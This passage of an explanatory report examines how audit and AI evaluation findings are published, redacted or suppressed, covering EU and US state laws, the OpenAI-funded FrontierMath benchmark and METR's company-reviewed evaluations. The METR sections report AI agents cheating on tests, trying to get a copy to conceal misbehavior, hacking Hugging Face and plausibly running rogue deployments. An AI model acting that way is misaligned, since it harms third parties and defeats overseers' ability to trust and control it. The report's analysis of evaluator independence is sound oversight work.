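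The European Union's Digital Services Act largely avoids this problem because the list of services that must be audited is public. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and must explain any part it could not examine. If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations and justify any it rejects.

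The platform must publish both the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information, or material that would endanger security or harm users, but it must send the Commission and the national regulator the complete version with its reasons for the cuts. If a similar rule had covered the India assessment, Meta could still have disagreed with Foley Hoag, but readers would have seen the findings it disputed. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, but the Act restricts this influence by banning fees that depend on the result, barring auditors from selling the platform other related services around the time of the audit, and limiting each auditor to ten consecutive years.

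### Frontier AI developers in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had already passed similar laws about safety plans and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory audit among Illinois's additions to the template those laws share.

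The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. From January 1, 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it complies with the Act, which includes following its own framework. The audit does not directly test whether a model is safe, and a developer with an undemanding framework could receive an excellent report.

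Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must post a high-level summary together with the auditor's report, so readers can check the summary against the original. The public could not do this for Facebook's India assessment. The report must describe any material deviations from the rules, as well as the auditor's method, the auditor's conflicts of interest and the information the auditor reviewed. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presented a narrow finding as a broad one, as HireVue did, would risk breaking the law.

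The developer also controls the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow. As with Facebook's confidentiality clause, the effect depends largely on who applies these categories, and the developer is the first to decide whether, for example, an auditor's account of a weak safeguard counts as "cybersecurity".

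Illinois gives outsiders less power than Europe does to question what the developer withholds. The developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and if they ask for access, they again get a version "with redactions". The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes. However, the audit provisions do not require the developer to hand it over. The developer must keep the full text while the model is in use and for five years afterward, which would at least let a court see it later.

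The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to work on the developer's own premises, and impose confidentiality. The audit provisions give the auditor no right to publish the report itself or to object publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. An auditor who thought the developer's summary was misleading might stay silent, as O'Neil did.

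The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the results. But factories in Gujarat could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, and Illinois developers will be able to do the same. The Act does not provide for random assignment of auditors, a central fund to pay them or repeat measurements. Publication might partly make up for this, since AI researchers can read an Illinois report and criticize a careless one, while the Gujarat audits went only to the factory and a regulator who barely read them. That depends on how much of each report is left after redaction.

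The timetable is also flexible, because the 30 days run from the day the developer receives the report and the audit provisions set no deadline for the auditor to finish it. The provisions also have no rules on who may comment on drafts. The Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent. The regime must include independent audits with requirements at least "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois, but this condition does not mention publishing the audits.

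Under a different part of the Act, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to publish the evaluators' reports. Readers will learn that an evaluator was involved, and perhaps what the developer thought of its findings. Whether the evaluator can publish its own version still depends on its agreement with the developer.

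### California's registered auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither seems to change who releases an audit. Under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, the state must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. According to the legislative digest, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, auditors must be independent of the company, must not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff, and must give the company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. The digest mentions no duty to publish that report.

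The lawmakers also softened the rules on independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version, according to its digest, bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could deliver a favorable report and join the company soon afterward.

The other law, SB 813, takes effect in January 2027 and creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. In an analysis written before the final vote, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Because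 the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor assessment can stay out.

| Law | What must appear | Who publishes it, and when | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Summary of bias audit results | The employer, before using the tool | Nobody, though auditors may omit very small groups from the ratios |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Full audit report and the platform's response | The platform, within three months of receiving the report | The platform, but regulators get the complete version |
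| Illinois, SB 315 | High-level summary and the auditor's report | The developer, within 30 days of receiving the report | The developer, and the state also gets the redacted version |
| California, AB 1405 | Information about registered auditors | The state, in a registry due by January 2029 | Not applicable, since the digest mentions no duty to publish audits |

California's registry will let people look up an auditor and report misconduct, which would have been useful in Gujarat. But it lists only auditors, so it won't show whether a company that announces a favorable audit had commissioned others.

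## Contracts that hide who paid, and the FrontierMath benchmark

Readers of HireVue's press release knew that HireVue had paid for the audit, so they could be wary of the praise in it. Some contracts keep readers from knowing who paid by forbidding the evaluator to name its sponsor, even if they let it publish every result.

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, was built under such a contract. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks progress in AI, collected the problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem was new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer program could check, such as a large number or a matrix. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced in *FrontierMath* on November 8, 2024 that none of the six leading models they tested had solved more than 2% of the problems. The announcement did not mention OpenAI.

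On December 20 OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper for the fifth time that same day, adding a line that thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The line did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

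Those facts emerged in January 2025, after someone complained on the online forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and explained that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data.

### What the contract allowed

Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the score without OpenAI's approval. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, and permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement to the public. Epoch asked for the second permission before the November announcement but received it shortly before OpenAI presented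 o3, and in the meantime it published the benchmark without naming OpenAI as its sponsor.

The clause was narrower than Besiroglu's apology suggested, so Epoch was responsible for some of the secrecy. Epoch acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, but had not done so systematically.

A company can have an honest reason for hiding such an order. Rivals who learned that OpenAI was buying 300 research-level mathematics problems could have guessed what its next model would be good at. The clause also covered a kind of information regardless of the scores, so it seems to pass the same test as a patent delay. Unlike a patent delay, though, the secrecy had no fixed end date, so Epoch could not speak until OpenAI agreed. OpenAI agreed when it had a record score to announce, although nothing shows that it waited for a good score.

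Even a fixed delay in naming the sponsor would have caused trouble here, because readers need to know who paid when they read the result. AAPOR's code requires pollsters to name their sponsor at once, but Epoch had no such duty, and for six weeks the public took FrontierMath for an independent project.

### What the clause hid, and from whom

The mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed only Epoch would use them, according to the LessWrong post that The Decoder cites. Some worried about the dangers of AI and might have refused to help a company improve its models. Others might have taken part but asked for a written ban on training with their problems. Patients in the Danish drug trials were in a similar position, because their consent documents omitted the limits on publication.

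A mathematician who contributed to the benchmark commented under another LessWrong post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, that the project clearly had an industry sponsor from the beginning and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the work but never sent it, and in hindsight was glad to have stayed.

Rival AI companies didn't know that a competitor owned the test. If they had known, Epoch would still have needed OpenAI's permission to give them the same access, but they could have objected to the comparison in OpenAI's chart, which put o3's 25.2% next to a previous best of 2.0%. Readers of the chart couldn't tell that only OpenAI had been able to study the problems beforehand.

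The word "unpublished" misled readers of the score. Meyer (2025) explains in the Fortune article *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* that new and unpublished problems are supposed to ensure that they were not in a model's training data. That reassurance is much weaker if the model's developer has the answers. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose its arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

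### A promise and a hold-out set

OpenAI verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, also said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. OpenAI had a reason to keep its word, because a test is useless to its owner once a model has memorized it, but outsiders had no way to check whether the company had done so.

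The second safeguard was a hold-out set, problems whose solutions Epoch would keep from OpenAI. This set did not exist yet when o3's score came out. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in January that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the set it was still developing. In the finished benchmark, Epoch withheld 50 of the 300 solutions, chosen at random, but OpenAI still received the questions.

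If a model has memorized the answers, it should do much better on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has than on the other 50, the hold-out set. If it scored 25% on the first group and 10% on the second, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the 15-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. A 5-point gap could easily be chance, so the hold-out set can expose large-scale cheating but would probably miss a small advantage.

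A hold-out test would also miss a subtler use of the problems. The LessWrong post on the lessons of the affair points out that a developer can benefit from a good test without training on it, by running it after every change to a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Some of those gains would be real improvements in mathematical ability, so the score on the hold-out problems would rise too. Other commenters doubted that this would help OpenAI much, since it could have hired mathematicians to write a private test. That is probably true, but a private test would not have given OpenAI a public record to announce.

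### OpenAI's score and Epoch's

OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, and Epoch published its own results two days later (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model solved about 10% of the problems.

| | OpenAI's test, December 2024 | Epoch's test, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased version of o3 | Released version of o3 |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Solutions available to OpenAI | All | All but about 50 |
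| Score | 25.2%, or about 45 problems | About 10%, or about 29 problems |

The different results have several possible innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which describes Epoch's testing methods, notes that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test. It suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and organizes its attempts), given the model more computing time per question, or used a different set of problems.

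The change in the problem set can't account for the whole drop. If the 290 problems included the earlier 180, and the released model had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the computing time, the scaffold or chance.

There is good evidence that the o3 OpenAI presented in December and the o3 it released differed in both the model and its computing time. At the December presentation, Mark Chen of OpenAI said the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*), so close listeners had a warning that ordinary users might not get the same performance. OpenAI later explained that it had tuned the released model for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*). The ARC Prize Foundation,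 which runs a separate reasoning test, also found the released o3 significantly worse than the version it had tested in December (The Decoder, *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*). OpenAI did not own that test, so its access to FrontierMath can't explain the drop there.

The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the released version would probably have kept some of that advantage, although a separate final model might not have. The more ordinary problem is that OpenAI ran the December test itself, on a model nobody else could use, and chose which settings to announce. For four months, the only FrontierMath score for o3 was the 25.2% from a model that OpenAI never released to the public.

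### What Epoch changed

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also revealed that the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot version. The November announcement now ends with a conflict-of-interest statement that covers OpenAI's ownership, its access and the 50 withheld solutions. A shorter note accompanies the scores, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which reuses the data, includes that note.

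| Work | Who paid | What the payer received | When the public learned of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (300 problems) | OpenAI | Ownership, all the questions and 250 solutions | Six weeks after the launch |
| Tier 4 (50 harder problems) | OpenAI | 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions | Before the problems were finished |
| Test of Grok 4 | xAI | A score that Epoch would publish either way | With the score |
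| Open Problems | Schmidt Sciences | No ownership of the problems | At the launch |

Epoch kept more from OpenAI in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, by withholding both the questions and the solutions of 20 private problems. This allowed a small check on memorization in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the private problems at least once in two runs, and that five of the eight came from the withheld group. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 11% of those it had seen. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern. With only eight solved problems, a split at least this favorable to the withheld group would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't exclude a small advantage from access.

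The Grok 4 test shows that a sponsor can pay an evaluator without hiding the payment or controlling the result. In July 2025 xAI, the company that makes Grok, paid Epoch for an evaluation and supplied free computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and promised to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a score of 2%. Epoch published that score and disclosed the payment. It also reported that connection errors had affected eight of the problems, most of which it had to mark as wrong, so the score may be too low.

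Epoch AI's newest benchmark, Open Problems, consists of questions no mathematician has solved. Epoch named the funder, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, at the top of the launch post, *FrontierMath*, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. It sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and in the same post it committed to sell to everyone on the same terms and never exclusively. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI is the only buyer so far, so a rival that dislikes OpenAI's advantage can buy the same access.

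Buyers who solve a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, but the launch post doesn't mention any duty to report failures. In June 2026 Epoch also stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website. As a result, readers may not learn how many attempts a company made. This matters less than it would for a poll or a benchmark score, because a correct solution to an unsolved problem is correct however many attempts it took.

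### What naming the sponsor leaves unsolved

If Epoch had named OpenAI as the funder in November 2024, the mathematicians could have made an informed choice about taking part, and readers could have treated the 25.2% score with more caution. But nobody outside OpenAI could have verified the score any sooner. Disclosure doesn't change who has the answers or who runs the test, and it doesn't stop a company from testing many versions of a model in private and announcing the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. Using problems withheld from OpenAI deals with access to the answers, and having Epoch run the test deals with who runs it. Dealing with selective reporting would require a record of every test that OpenAI ran.

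OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of FrontierMath after the disclosure, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch released this corrected second version of the benchmark in June 2026, with 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. In the first version, OpenAI had the solutions to about 280 of the 350 problems, or 80%, counting the two public problems in Tier 4. The note beside the scores doesn't give the size of the current subset, so readers have to follow a link to the conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 led the ranking when the new version came out, so OpenAI's ownership evidently did not stop Epoch from publishing a result that favored a competitor.

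The benchmark also contained errors that disclosing its funding would not have revealed. In 2024 Epoch had estimated from a sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The second version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original benchmark. Both o3 scores came from the uncorrected version, in which a wrong reference answer could have caused a correct solution to be marked wrong. Keeping the problems secret prevented companies from training on them, but it also meant that most mathematicians who might have found the mistakes never saw them.

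## Review, redaction and silent exit in AI safety evaluations

OpenAI could hide its role in FrontierMath, but it could not stop Epoch AI from publishing a score. By contrast, readers of reports by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have usually known which company gave it access, but that company has had some power over what they read. METR describes these terms in its reports, often in a footnote, so outsiders can compare projects.

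| Published | Subject | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| May 8, 2026 | Part of Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| May 19, 2026 | Internal AI use at four companies | No approval of the text, but each company could redact its own information or leave unannounced |
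| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| August 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The terms did not loosen steadily. Five weeks after METR published a report over which four companies had no right of approval, OpenAI again required its own approval of a report on one of its models.

### Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff

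METR was part of the Alignment Research Center when it tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. People then began to call it an auditor, which could have given the companies credit for an audit that never took place. METR wrote that it had not audited either model, because the work was an informal pilot and nobody formally expected it to affect the decision to release them. It had also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. According to OpenAI, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts.

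By August 2025 METR was publishing detailed reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve them. Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts from the GPT-5 report in a reply on the LessWrong forum. METR had removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

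The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about the model. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Readers could therefore learn that OpenAI had reassured METR, but not the exact wording of its assurances. Even if the cuts did not change METR's conclusions, they made it harder for others to check how well the evidence supported them.

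METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, followed in November. A footnote explained that METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would review the report for confidential information, not to approve its conclusions about safety. METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on access the public now had. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

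One number in the report shows what that right could cover. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It put this model's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, then estimated the longest time horizon OpenAI's models might reach within six months. To do this, it had to guess how long OpenAI might have had equally capable models before releasing this one, and it assumed 60 days. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information about this. METR wrote that the information made it more confident in its upper limit of 20 hours, which it considered too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying.

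If the confidential information had instead shown that OpenAI's internal models were much further ahead, METR's warning would have depended on non-public information, and OpenAI could have blocked it. The reassuring version also needed OpenAI's approval, but the company had no obvious reason to refuse it.

The schedule also gave METR little time to contest cuts. METR had two weeks with the model. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent its draft for review on November 14 and published on November 19. A university that gives a drug company thirty days to review a paper has more than those five days to contest a cut.

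### Four companies and the option to leave

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public information it could use.

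The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft as notice a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

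Two other terms gave the companies more control than their lack of an approval right suggests. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the first piece of its own non-public information for the report. By then, METR had written the private reports, so a company could read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw.

A withdrawal of this kind can bias the result for a whole industry. Suppose METR had scored the safeguards of five companies from 0 to 100 (it published no such scores), with every score equally likely. On average, the five companies would score 50 and the weakest would score about 17. If the weakest withdrew, the other four would average about 58, and readers of the report could not tell that a fifth company had taken part.

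METR offered the exit because it depends on good relations with the companies, some of which might otherwise have refused to start. Readers wouldn't hear about those refusals either, but a company refusing at the start can act only on what it expects METR to find. A company that leaves after reading its private report is acting on the actual findings, and only this makes the published results selective. Closing the exit before METR delivered the private reports would have removed most of that problem, but companies would have had to commit before knowing the findings.

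The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR's report states that nobody redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR decided what was important and calls that judgment subjective. It removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not mark where it had done so.

METR's assessment of the cuts is better than a company's description of its own cuts, which is all that Illinois law will require of AI developers, because METR had read the full text. But METR judged only whether a cut mattered to its own conclusions. A reader with a different question, such as which of the four companies monitored its agents most closely, could not tell whether the companies had cut the answer.

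### An adverse finding that Anthropic did not block

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, for example by speeding up AI development beyond human control. Anthropic let METR examine this argument and non-public material behind it, and METR published its disagreement on May 8.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen it. Five of the 16 chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

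METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the wide answer categories, the small sample and the survey's title, which showed employees that the purpose was to decide on a safety level. Following up only with the employees who had given worrying answers could also have pushed the results toward low risk, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. The claim about all 16 was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, and an outsider could not have discovered it from the Risk Report.

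METR found the report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. If it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic could have blocked publication of all of this. The non-disclosure agreement let it review the text, mainly for redactions, and METR would have been able to indicate any it made. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic also had a general veto. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR has said it wants to limit such reviews to redactions in future.

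Anthropic also let METR say publicly, at any stage, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto riskier to use, because people who knew about the review could have asked what happened to it. Participants in the Frontier Risk Report did not face that question if they left.

METR wrote two versions of the review. One covered the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. The published version takes account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops two criticisms, including the one about the employee who never answered. An appendix describes the two dropped criticisms, so readers, unlike those of the pymetrics audit, can see what METR had found and what it expected Anthropic to fix.

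It is debatable how much this shows about the veto, because the review criticized Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion, an outcome most companies could tolerate. No one outside the companies has seen what happens when METR has a draft that calls a model dangerous and the company can veto it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's approval right returned in June 2026, when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. The footnote about OpenAI's legal powers is nearly the same as in November. The report was still unflattering. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the time horizon almost meaningless, since METR got 11 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, 71 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted them as success. METR also reported that OpenAI had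 told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices.

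METR's reviewers had planned to stay two days, from July 29 to 31. On that visit and a second one on August 5 and 6, they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They told OpenAI that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. They therefore had most of the evidence for only the last two of their six days, and the report came out on August 26. OpenAI greatly improved the report by reopening the data, and METR thanked it for doing so, but METR had no right to insist on it.

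On July 28, a day before the agreement, METR published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's account of the proposal allows a comparison with the agreement.

| What METR recommended | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and reproducing the behavior | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
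| Complete transcripts | A selected set, then one covering the great majority of the agents involved |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that it had. The test's designers, who are outside OpenAI, estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful and probably right, but the investigators could not ask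 how OpenAI's training had produced the behavior, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these quotations, and METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR placed a redaction statement on the first page, as it had in May.

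After evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not altered the report's tone. This time, in addition to the redactions, METR edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of these edits may have improved the text, since a company can notice unfair emphasis as well as factual errors. Readers can't tell whether they did, because METR did not publish the earlier wording.

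OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page document with the investigators' 91-page one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described the outside work as a "third-party assessment" that had informed the company's own analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope, but a reader could easily take this description to mean that METR had checked it.

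Several readers who discussed the investigation online objected that it covered too few days and too few questions. One argued that no other industry would call a report independent when its subject could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Another thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that the agents had begun cooperating before the period its transcripts covered. METR had seen only one transcript from before July 6, and OpenAI's presentation of the incident had described unauthorized message boards in training since May. The reply was that root causes were out of scope, as the report had stated. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back, and that the alternative was an account by OpenAI alone.

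The critics are right about what the word "independent" usually means. Withdrawing would have sent a strong signal, but the public would not have learned most of what it now knows about how the agents organized the attack. METR made the choice easier to judge by publishing a limits statement, several pages long, that describes its access, its terms and what it could not check.

One of the investigators also wrote about the case under her own name in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she marked as her personal view and not her employer's. She called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". Evaluators can express themselves outside a report that the company has commented on, and blunter judgments may end up in personal posts. But confidentiality still covers any non-public facts behind those judgments.

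### Restraint that no clause requires

METR has twice described a form of influence that appears in none of these agreements. The Frontier Risk Report says that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. By its own account, METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In August it added that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had been aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. METR stood by its conclusions in both cases.

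An evaluator knows that it will need access to a company's models again and that the company will decide whether to grant it. It therefore concedes some points before the company has read a draft, without anyone at OpenAI or Google having to ask. A lawyer would find nothing wrong with the contract, and removing any veto over publication would not remove the incentive.

Dropping a weak claim is ordinary editing, and an evaluator that published every suspicion would deserve less trust. But the report becomes biased if the evaluator keeps equally weak claims that flatter the company. All the dropped claims METR mentions were unflattering. Suppose an evaluator has ten favorable and ten unfavorable borderline claims, and it keeps all the favorable ones but only half of the others. The borderline claims in its report will favor the company two to one, even if each cut was reasonable. METR gives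 no figures for what it left out, so the real effect could be trivial.

The pollution auditors in Gujarat are better evidence that the pressure exists in general. METR refuses fees, which removes the most obvious form of the problem, but it still needs access. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI also supplied computing credits that METR valued at roughly $400,000. A commenter under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

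The developer usually has more bargaining power than the evaluator, but this can change. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI needed an outside investigator, and it reopened its data twice. An evaluator's bargaining position is probably strongest in the weeks after a public failure, before the terms of the investigation are signed.

Avoiding comparisons weakens the pressure Grossman described for companies to disclose. If readers can't compare the companies in a report, the one with the best safeguards gains little from taking part and the one with the worst loses little. METR avoided comparisons because it thought companies might not take part if they expected a ranking, and with four participants it may have been right.

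METR's disclosure shows readers the direction of the likely bias but not which claims are missing, so they can't correct any particular finding. A more useful safeguard would set the rules before anyone has seen results, for instance by listing the topics every report must cover and the grounds on which a company may cut material. METR wrote that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see. Its staff have worked on one such standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

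### A government tester with the same dependence

A public body doesn't have to raise money, and it can answer to a parliament instead of a company. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. But its work with developers is voluntary, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* attributes its influence to "close working relationships" with the companies.

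The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in a description of its approach that it aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. It has also said that its tests do not certify that a system is safe, and that it can't release all the results because they often contain sensitive material.

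The AI Safety Institute's first results appeared in May 2024 and covered five models, which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the models came from major laboratories but that their names were unknown. The tests had shown that basic tricks could get past the models' safeguards, so the names would have been useful to customers choosing between them.

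These five models were already available to the public, according to the AI Security Institute (2024), so the institute could presumably have tested and named them without anyone's permission. It may have withheld the names because they would help attackers or turn an early, imperfect test into a ranking. It also needed the same companies to provide their next models before release, and withholding names to protect that access would be the kind of restraint that METR describes. No published source shows which reason mattered most.

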